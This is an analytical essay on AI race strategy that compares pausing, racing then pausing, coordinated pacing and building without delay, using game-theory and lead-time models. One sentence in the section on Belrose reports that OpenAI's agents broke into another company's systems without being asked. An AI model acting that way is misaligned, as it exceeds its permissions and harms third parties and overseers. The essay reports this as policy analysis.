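Alexander's post *Against SURA*, from around the start of November 2026, argues that calls for companies to stop alone would ruin this fallback. Plan A depends on public awareness, informed politicians and technology for checking that others have paused, while Plan C depends on companies whose people take alignment seriously. Those people are the most likely to listen to claims that quitting is the only ethical course. If they leave, or if their whole company stops, the frontier passes to people who worry less about alignment and have less reason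 to use a lead for safety.

The strength of this argument depends on how likely each plan is to work. Suppose the world has a 15% chance of agreeing on Plan A, which goes well 95% of the time, and otherwise follows Plan C, which goes well 60% of the time. The overall chance of a good outcome is then about 65%, and Plan C accounts for almost four fifths of it. A campaign that advocates only stopping might raise the chance of Plan A to 20%. It would still do more harm than good if it lowered Plan C's success rate by more than about two percentage points.

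Someone who gives Plan C only a 10% chance of going well should reach the opposite conclusion, because the same campaign would then be worthwhile even if it halved that chance. Much of the disagreement over SURA is therefore about whether anyone can align a superintelligence during a race. Alexander lists despair about alignment among the beliefs that would make SURA sensible. But he also thinks SURA hurts the chances of Plan A, which would leave the campaign with no benefit to offset its harm. Mowshowitz expects moderate forms of SURA to help both plans, and Irving objects that Alexander neglects pauses that end if nobody else pauses.

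### What a lead buys

Plan C only works if the careful companies have enough time. Imagine a company whose AI is on the edge of being dangerous, and which needs six months to make the next step safe. It stops all its capability research to do the safety work, while its nearest rival carries on. With a one-month lead, it gets through a sixth of the work before the rival catches up. With three months it gets through half, and with twelve it finishes with six months to spare. Half of the work may give much less than half of the protection, because a half-built test for deception might not catch anything.

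The lead will probably shrink once the company stops. Rivals can copy its published ideas, or train their own models on the output of its models, a technique called distillation. They can also speed up by buying more computing power or giving more of their research to AI. Suppose that copying removes a fraction c of the work that the rival still has to do, and that the rival does the rest s times as fast as before. A lead of L months then lasts

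L(1 − c)/s months

The table uses c = 1/3 and s = 1.5, which are made-up but fairly modest values.

| Lead when the company stops | Time if the rival carries on as before | Time if it copies a third of the remaining work | Time if it also works 1.5 times as fast | Share of the six-month task finished in that last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 0.7 months | 0.4 months | 7% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 2 months | 1.3 months | 22% |
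| 12 months | 12 months | 8 months | 5.3 months | 89% |

With both kinds of shrinkage, even a year's lead isn't quite enough. The company would need 13.5 months.

A company could lose its lead overnight if a rival stole its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because the rival would then have the model. If the risk of theft is 5% a month, the company has about a 74% chance of getting through six months without a theft, even if it started years ahead.

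AI could also shorten the safety work, which is a reason to save the lead for late in the race. According to CA23, Anthropic's conduct suggests that its real plan is to race to the most capable AI it believes it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. If such an AI tripled the speed of that research, the six-month task would take two months. A three-month lead would then be enough against a rival that carried on as before, but not against one that copied and sped up as in the table. A rival only slightly behind would probably have an AI almost as useful for its own research.

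Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that any lead a company could hold would be enough. He thinks getting the risk very low requires many years of slowdown, even with AI helping on safety research, and America's lead over China is much shorter than that. If he is right, the six-month task in the example is much too short.

### Whose lead it is

CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month available for a pause when it needs one, which on the figures above is enough for less than a sixth of the task. But this is a forecast about one company, whereas Alexander wants several companies to pause together. If the second company is one month behind the leader and the third is eight months behind, the leader can pause alone for one month before losing its lead, but the top two can pause together for eight months before the third catches up with the leader.

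A joint lead lasts only until the nearest company outside the group catches up. On Amodei's estimates, that would usually take an American company a few months at most and a Chinese one no more than 6 to 12 months. To get the longer lead, the careful companies would have to bring in every American developer near the frontier, including those least worried about alignment. Plan C would then look much like a national pause and need much of the same political work as Plan A.

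The companies must also be willing to give up their lead for safety. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

Anthropic's latest commitments show how little time a frontier developer may give up for safety. It has promised that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He assumes that six more generations of Claude models would follow once AI starts to improve itself quickly, which he considers optimistic. The 14-day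 waits would then total 12 weeks.

Lifland has modeled the effect and judges it less harshly. He predicts that if a 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid improvement, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. If the full delay fell on Anthropic, it would lose half of a one-month lead by the first milestone and the rest by the second. By contrast, in his model, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The company's other research continues during the delay, so it loses hardly any of its lead and the world gets hardly any extra time.

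### What every racer could say

CA23 predicts that the plan will end with Anthropic completing a rapid cycle of AI self-improvement and gambling on a "pivotal act", a single decisive action meant to make the world safe from other people's AI. A day later, Amodei wrote that the Race to the Top is not a rush to build a safe AI before someone else builds a dangerous one. Plan C does involve roughly that kind of rush, at least until the pause, and Buterin finds this part the hardest to accept.

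Buterin's complaint that any confident racer could endorse the same plan rests partly on one of Alexander's own essays. In it, Alexander distinguished weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence, from logical argument, which works better for people who are right. People who rely on the first kind can win only by coincidence. A lead in AI is of the first kind, since it is as useful to a reckless company as to a careful one. Buterin suspects that in the average conflict both sides have equally good reason to think they are right, and that a side that shows no mercy may therefore ruin everyone.

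Plan C differs from ordinary racing in that it includes a pause, which a company that only wanted to win would skip. But the pause comes near the end. Until then, careful and reckless companies both build as fast as they can, and outsiders can only rely on what the companies say to tell them apart. Buterin also thinks the plan could make the safety-focused companies distrust one another, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). That would be a serious problem, since each has to trust the others to stop at the most valuable moment of the race.

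In reply, Alexander agreed that the careful companies might fail to negotiate a pause, but he did not think they should surrender if they tried their hardest and failed. He compared SURA to asking the better party's candidates to drop out partway through an election and let the worse party win. He also compared it to leaving Twitter, which he hates but stays on because he thinks bad people would dominate public debate if all the good and honest people left.

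Pace's reply of December 3, 2026, recasts two more of Alexander's cases. In the nuclear case, firing more than 100 weapons would kill everyone. One country secretly builds enough to threaten the world, and another starts stockpiling so that it can make the threat first and then disarm its rival. In the Twitter case, a new social network is so addictive that its users are dying. A second group builds a network with the same effect and plans to make it harmless once everyone has joined. Pace asks whether he should join the second network or condemn both.

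The second network is a fair analogy for Plan C because its founders intend to fix it. Whether anyone should join depends on how likely the founders are to succeed before the network kills its users. For AI, that depends on how long the lead is and how much safety work can be done in that time. Alexander's choice would be easier to defend if the careful companies had a joint lead of a year and a clear idea of the remaining work. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence suggests that this work is still poorly understood.

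## The case for slowing down only together

Scott Alexander wants the careful companies to race first and pause together later. Many people in the industry would rather slow down sooner. They think AI is advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, and that a developer should slow down if its rivals do the same. But they also think a developer that slowed down alone would just give the lead to whoever carried on.

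### Trust or enforcement

The two developers from the earlier example show when this position makes sense. Each puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% for its own AGI and 40% for its rival's. Each developer values waiting together at 0.95, building alone at 0.8, a race it has even odds of winning at 0.7, and waiting while the other builds at 0.6.

Let s be the chance that the rival waits. Waiting is then worth 0.95s + 0.6(1 − s) and building is worth 0.8s + 0.7(1 − s), so waiting is better when

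0.15s > 0.1(1 − s)

A developer should wait whenever s, the chance that the other will wait, is above 0.4. The outcome of an assurance game like this one therefore depends on what the players expect of each other. Both developers should wait if each sees a 50% chance that the other will, but both should build if each puts that chance at 30%, even though their goals and the dangers they see are the same in both cases.

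Suppose a developer also values the profit or power it would gain from finishing first at w, measured on the same scale as the value of safe AGI. Building alone is then worth 0.8 + w, and an even race is worth 0.7 + w/2.

| Private prize | Both wait | Build alone | Both build | Wait while the rival builds | Wait only if the rival's chance of waiting is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 40% |
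| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Never |

If the prize is worth between 0.15 and 0.5, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by building whatever the rival does, but both would rather wait together than race. If it is worth more than 0.5, both prefer racing to waiting together, so neither has a reason to want an agreement.

In an assurance game, developers need to trust each other, and they can build that trust by letting each other see what they are doing. Trust isn't enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because with a prize of 0.2, a developer that is certain its rival will wait still gains 0.05 by building. To deter it, somebody has to impose a penalty of more than 0.05, or more than 0.1 if half of all cheats escape punishment.

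In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, applies similar reasoning to two countries. He supposes that humanity has a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if neither rushes. He calls this a stag hunt, another name for an assurance game. If each country cares only about humanity's survival and has an even chance of winning a race, it should hold back as long as the other is more than about 11% likely to do so. The required trust is much lower than in the developers' case because the benefit of waiting is much larger.

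Carlsmith concludes from this that a government may bring about the race it predicts by announcing that its rival will obviously cheat and that it will therefore cheat too. He adds that reality could be worse than either game, because one player might not believe in the danger at all. That player would rush whatever the others did and wouldn't want an agreement to slow down.

The more developers there are, the harder it is to trust that all of them will wait, even if each is sensible. Suppose a developer has four rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of waiting. The chance that all four wait is 41%, just above the 40% threshold for waiting. With a fifth rival it falls to 33%, so the developer should build, even though each rival is still likely to wait.

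According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), AI companies are in the "classic prisoner's dilemma". Their leaders say they would slow down if the others did, which would make it an assurance game, but the money at stake gives each company a reason to keep going even if the others slow down. Outsiders can't see how much a company privately values winning, so a sensible agreement would include inspections and penalties even if everyone's intentions turned out to be good.

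### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 people have signed. The signatories write that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They say society may need "the option to buy time", but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Their one request is for the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

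The open letter from frontier lab employees doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stresses this point, which allowed people with quite different views to sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, only that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

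The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape its wording. Support among ordinary staff is harder to judge. A July 28 count, which took each company's size from LinkedIn, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Some employees who did not sign may never have seen the statement, and Mowshowitz thinks the organizers concentrated on senior people.

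Nate Soares thought the statement was still too soft. Its first sentence says that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this isn't guaranteed. Soares replied that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilization or a chance above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed that much about a bridge, somebody would close it immediately. Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was weak but thought that blunter wording would have attracted fewer signatures. A drawback of the soft wording is that people who agree the world needs a way to slow AI development may disagree completely about when to use it.

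### Amodei's plan and September 12

Amodei went further in his September essay and said that developers must slow down now. Under what he calls pacing, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He says that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

His plan has three steps. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who would report incidents and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators, because the other two steps need other people's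 consent.

According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei ranks possible global agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. It would be harder to get rival governments to test models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country with its deterrent. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and might make AI much safer.

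His numbers are hard to reconcile without that last step. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the risk, but he also says that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead over China, which he puts at 6 to 12 months at best. Democracies acting alone could therefore get the lower end of the extra time he wants, and only by using up their whole lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic because he thinks America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China.

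The essay came out at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday, September 12. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how other AI leaders responded over the next nine hours. At about 11, Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed at 12:30 p.m. "that we need to pace the frontier". In an interview published that day, he also said that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but "the details need working through".

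Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would have them too. Musk and Hassabis supported the general direction but announced no such commitment. None of the four said how much slower development should be, when the slowdown would start or which model they would hold back. Berkowitz wondered whether they even agreed on what "slow" meant. Other technology leaders disliked the idea. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* that some objected to the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own.

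By November Amodei was asking for legislation based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier development more generally. Amodei adds, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that a company should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness even if it has complied with AI legislation. He still considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

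A law addresses the prisoner's dilemma better than the September statements did, because a government can punish a company that breaks it. The speed limit would matter more in a race than the other principles, because it would constrain companies most when AI was improving fastest. But its effect depends on how low the limit is set. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research is a kind of speed limit, but a very mild one.

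### Kinds of restraint, and their dangers

Carlsmith's essay, written six months before Amodei's plan, uses "capability restraint" for the ability to steer AI development and hold it back when safety requires it. One actor can exercise it alone by "burning a lead", which means using the time it has gained over its rivals to work on safety, or by dropping out of the race. Carlsmith thinks that both can easily fall short, and that rivals also need to restrain themselves collectively, through agreements with one another or under an outside authority.

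Carlsmith also separates "red-lighting", or stopping development, from "green-lighting", or approving the next step once it is safe enough. Advocates of a pause often plan only for stopping. He would prefer a permanent system in which developers have to show at each new level of capability that going further is safe. He thinks such a system is fairly easy to design within one country. Aviation regulators certify planes without building them, and an AI regulator could likewise approve models without controlling them or passing one company's secrets to another.

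Approving new models is much harder when the agreement is between rival countries. To get approval for a new model, America might have to show its most valuable methods to inspectors who could be working for China. If those methods leaked, they would help any secret project that had gone undetected under the agreement and shorten the safe period.

Such projects could get far with few chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a group with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years. It might take longer if the pause slowed research, or less time if AI sped it up. Carlsmith concludes that an international coalition could probably hold dangerous systems back for a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

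He worries most that restraint could concentrate power. An international agreement might push all frontier work into a single project, or depend on one country strong enough to force the others to comply. Democracies could also lose ground to authoritarian states, and a clumsy slowdown could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. If progress built up behind the restrictions and then arrived all at once, society would have no chance to adapt.

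Even a delay that works perfectly also leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would end both, another year of waiting is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks the first few years of delay would easily meet this threshold but later years might not, so he disagrees with advocates of pausing until AI is proven safe.

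### Waiting for somebody else

"Only together" can become an excuse, because every company can sincerely support a joint slowdown and carry on at full speed until one exists. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asks what makes coordination so difficult for the people at the top, some of whom say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. An ordinary person couldn't arrange a pause, but the heads of the leading companies have far more power to try. The events of September 12 partly support her, since four rivals agreed in public within a day. But their companies' later releases suggest that following through is harder than agreeing in public.

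Such agreement is weak evidence. In the assurance game, a developer that secretly intends to build has an expected payoff of 0.8 if its rival waits and 0.7 if its rival races. It gains by persuading the rival to slow down, so it would call for a joint slowdown even without meaning to take part. David Sacks, a former Trump official, made this point more bluntly late that Saturday. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

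People who want a joint slowdown can answer that a developer can go first without stopping. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the employees' statement but also wanted companies to start designing pacing mechanisms before the government got involved. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law before working on safety. Small steps also limit the damage if a rival doesn't respond. In the example, a developer that waits while its rival builds ends up 0.1 worse off than if it had raced. If the loss is proportional to the size of the step, a step a tenth as large would put about 0.01 at risk, and the developer could see what its rival did before taking another.

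"Only together" is therefore a good argument against one company stopping for years, but a poor one against a company delaying for several weeks and inviting others to match it. OpenAI's postponed share sale and Anthropic's six-week training delay are more informative than the statements of September 12 because each company gave something up. But neither company offered its move as a step for others to match, so a rival could reasonably ignore both.

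### Who benefits, and who decides

Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which Karpf thinks is currently winning the race. He points out that Amodei wants governments to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and that Amodei isn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Amodei says that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

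A rule can be good even if a company has an interest in it. If a slowdown protects Anthropic's position, Anthropic is more likely to keep to it. The difficulty is getting companies that are behind to agree, since they would be agreeing to stay behind. How much the leader gains depends on the rule. Testing requirements are harder on small companies, which have less revenue to pay for them, while a limit on recursive self-improvement would first restrict the companies whose AI already does the most research. Karpf's objection is therefore stronger against testing requirements than against a limit on self-improvement.

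Karpf's more basic complaint is that the industry shouldn't set its own pace. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them, and that without that requirement the industry tends to capture its monitors. He expects Anthropic's evaluators to end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

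Karpf is less persuasive when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The September essay called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies, and the November essay is mostly about legislation. But a company can still shape a law by writing the first draft, as Anthropic did with the bill that leaked in October. Karpf would rather see the government use the powers it already has. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

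Some people inside the companies also want the decision to be made outside them. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the employees' statement, wrote that democratic processes should determine the pace of progress, and that this requires the public to know how fast the companies are moving and what risks they are taking. A national regulator could also solve the coordination problem among American companies, since each would know that the others faced the same limit, but it couldn't impose that limit on a developer in China.

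## The case for building without delay

People who want to stop, race carefully or slow down together all think extra time before AGI would be valuable. Others think the harm from delay would outweigh the benefits, or that trying to delay AGI would make things worse. Some of them say that people will die during a delay whom AGI could have saved, or that AGI's benefits justify a risk of catastrophe. Others say that China wouldn't stop, or that pauses backfire. These arguments rest on different premises, so someone who expects China to cooperate might still want to build quickly for the sake of people who are dying now.

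### Deaths during a delay

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) counts those deaths as a harm of waiting, because he expects an aligned superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse aging. Bostrom is a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI. He now compares developing it to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who will die sooner or later without the operation, and he objects to the comparison with Russian roulette.

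His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence held everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. If the launch has probability x of killing everyone, their expected remaining life is 1,400(1 − x) years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, x would have to be below 33%.

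Few people want to wait forever, so his next model is more useful. It lets the developer delay while safety work reduces the risk. Let m₀ be a person's yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the yearly risk after a successful one (1/1,400). Safety work reduces the launch risk at a continuous rate r. People's expected remaining life is longest if the launch comes when that risk has fallen to

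(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Another year of safety work removes a share of the remaining launch risk, but some people who would have lived for centuries die during that year. Once the launch risk is low enough, waiting loses more life than it saves. The table gives the delays that Bostrom recommends for four starting risks, and its last column gives the launch risk implied by the formula.

| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Launch once the risk is down to |
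|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

Under the model, long delays are best when the risk starts high and safety work is slow but not hopeless. The best delay also gets longer if people care less about years in the distant future. With a 3% yearly discount, a developer that starts at a 50% risk and removes 1% of the risk a year should wait 29 years instead of launching at once. The best delay gets shorter again if life after AGI is much better as well as longer.

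Bostrom's death rate makes waiting look more harmful than it is. He gets 2.5% a year by spreading a 40-year life expectancy evenly over time, but most people's risk of death is low until they are old. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75% of the world's population a year. With that rate in the formula, a developer that removes 10% of the risk each year should launch when the risk falls to 6%, not 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, it should wait about 11 years instead of eight months. The best delay would be slightly shorter, because people alive now would die at a higher rate as they aged. A developer that starts at 5% should still launch at once, so the case for building without delay still holds for anyone who thinks the risk is already that low.

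### Racing to AGI and then pausing

Bostrom also considers when a pause would be most useful. He assumes that safety work speeds up once researchers have the actual AGI to study, and slows again after they have solved the easier problems. In one scenario, where AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20%, the best choice in his model is to pause for about nine months once AGI arrives. If the developer could also choose how fast to get there, the best choice would be to build AGI immediately and then wait 1.3 years before launching it, a strategy Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

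This is close to Scott Alexander's Plan C, in which careful companies race first and pause near the end. Bostrom thinks that a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead is a relatively attractive kind, because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, which is shorter than his own scenario requires.

*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues that developers won't judge the risk rationally once AI reaches human level. Pausing would certainly cost them profit, while catastrophe would be only a possibility, and they would be under great pressure to believe that continuing was safe. *AI pause the case for ASAP* adds that stopping takes time and that one pause would make another more likely. Bostrom fears instead that people would find an early pause pointless and refuse a later one. There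 is little evidence either way, though Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can stop one part of its work and plan to restart it.

### Whose lives count, and who has agreed

The calculation counts only people alive now. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom instead counted everyone who might ever live, and argued that a delay of more than 10 million years could be worthwhile if it cut existential risk by one percentage point. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he wouldn't endorse the narrower view, which counts only people alive now, all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view.

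One commenter replied that, by this reasoning, earlier generations would have gambled humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality. Another defended the focus on living people because most people direct their money, votes and concern toward them. But people can care more about their parents than about distant descendants and still give those descendants some weight, and even a little weight changes the answer a good deal. If all future generations together count only as much as the people alive today, the 6% launch risk falls to about 3%, and if they count nine times as much, to below 1%.

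In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger from AI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. He was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

Surgery normally requires the patient's consent, but a developer that launched AGI would be putting eight billion people at risk, including many who had refused. Bostrom says that his analysis could inform such a decision without settling who should make it. By his reasoning, the old, sick and poor should want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. A result that is good on average can also be bad for particular people. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. His model may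 give a government or an electorate a reason to accept some risk, but it doesn't give a company the right to accept that risk on their behalf.

### How much risk wealth can justify

AGI could also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return. He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He values a year of an average American's life at about six times what that person consumes in a year, so a 1% risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. Because the 10% gain is larger, society should go ahead under these assumptions.

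As people get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with further consumption. Society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value.

With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. In that case, society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction. Economists often assume stronger risk aversion, measured by γ (gamma), which is 1 for logarithmic utility. With a γ of 2, each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before, and society stops after four and a half years, 57% richer and having taken a 4% risk. With a γ of 3, the risk is 2%. If the AI were twice as dangerous, at 2% a year, society shouldn't use it at all, even with logarithmic utility.

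The answers differ so much because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. In Jones's model with a γ of 2, an average American has a well-being of 6, and infinite wealth would raise it only to 7. If incomes would otherwise stay flat, infinite wealth would be worth up to a one-in-seven chance of extinction. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide half of that gain anyway, which lowers the limit to about 7%. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing.

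In a second model, society takes the whole risk once, when it adopts AI. The highest risk it should accept is:

| Risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite wealth at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 5% | 7% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 2% | 3% | 27% |

Longer lives justify much more risk than greater wealth does, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do. Evan Hubinger estimates a greater than 10% chance that AI kills everyone. For a society with a γ of 2 or more, that risk is too high to accept for wealth alone, so the case for building depends on longer lives, as Bostrom's does.

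If AI brings only wealth, giving future generations more weight lowers the acceptable risk. If AI also halves the death rate, Jones finds that giving them more weight can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, since future people would live longer too. But he compares using AI with never using it. Waiting for safer AI could bring future generations the same long lives at a lower risk.

Jones acknowledges that his models leave out this option. Houlden (2024) extends the models in *The AI Dilemma* to include safety progress, and a 2025 correction to his code showed that pausing is best under some assumptions. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, because nobody would be left to recover. People in his model also wouldn't all accept the same gamble, because poor people have more to gain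 from growth. Rich people, including most AI researchers, should be more cautious.

### A rival state that won't stop

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposes a pause because he thinks it would let China get ahead. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said on September 8, 2026, according to Axios. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports that he also said "there is no day after tomorrow" if China comes out on top. His view predates that week's warnings from AI researchers. Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* that he took the same view in June.

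In the earlier formula, a developer's choice depends on how likely he thinks China is to continue and how much worse he thinks a Chinese victory would be than an American one. Suppose that American and Chinese AGI each carry a 20% risk, that waiting together is worth 95% as much as safe American AGI, and that America would win a race. If safe Chinese AGI were worth as much as safe American AGI, America would gain nothing by building first. If safe Chinese AGI were worth nothing, America should build whenever it thinks China is more than 16% likely to build anyway. If it were worth half as much as safe American AGI, the threshold would be 27%.

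So Bessent doesn't need to be certain that China would continue. His case depends more on how bad a Chinese victory would be and on America's chance of preventing one. If America had only a 50% chance of winning the race and safe Chinese AGI were worth nothing, the threshold would rise from 16% to 58%. This leaves open whether racing would improve America's position and whether China would keep an agreement.

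Eight days later, Bessent was also open to discussing shared risks with China, according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*. By November the two governments had set up a dialogue on superintelligence. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes plans to exchange model-testing methods and communicate about serious incidents, but no commitment to slow down.

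The argument is weaker as advice to a single company, since its American rivals would still be competing with China if it held back. Bessent can speak for the American government, but most of the people who would bear the risk live outside both the United States and China and have no say in either government's choice.

### Pauses that backfire

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) argued that alignment researchers learn by testing their ideas on capable systems, and that a pause would leave them with GPT-4, then the leading model, or something weaker. She also expected research to move to countries with looser rules. Chips would keep improving during a pause, she argued, so AI could advance suddenly when it ended.

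Belrose's argument about research has lost much of its force. A pause in December 2026 would leave researchers with GPT-6 Astra and its rivals to study, and developers still can't reliably check how those models behave. She also thought alignment was going well. OpenAI's agents have since broken into another company's systems without anyone asking them to, which makes that optimism harder to maintain.

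A pause would still risk a sudden leap in AI capability when it ended. Belrose estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, so it would grow about 1.7 times during a two-year pause. If researchers also kept improving algorithms at the rate Joe Carlsmith cites, a developer could do about 14 times as much with the same budget when the pause ended. Stopping algorithm research as well, or lifting the pause in steps, would reduce the jump, but Belrose doubted that politicians would manage this carefully.

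Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, worried that a pause would never end. He estimated a 10–50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on combining DNA from different organisms, but many countries' bans on human cloning have lasted. Germany's three-month nuclear power moratorium in 2011 became part of a complete phase-out. An AI pause could also become indefinite, because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is safe.

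Barnett also argued that enforcing such a ban for decades would probably take a global police state. As chips and algorithms improved, more people would be able to afford to train dangerous AI, and governments would have to watch them all. This makes a permanent ban more frightening but also less likely, since governments might fail to enforce it. One commenter on Belrose's essay pointed out that the world has mostly contained nuclear weapons without a tyrannical world government. That precedent is more encouraging for a ban lasting some years, while advanced AI still needs huge data centers, than for one lasting generations.

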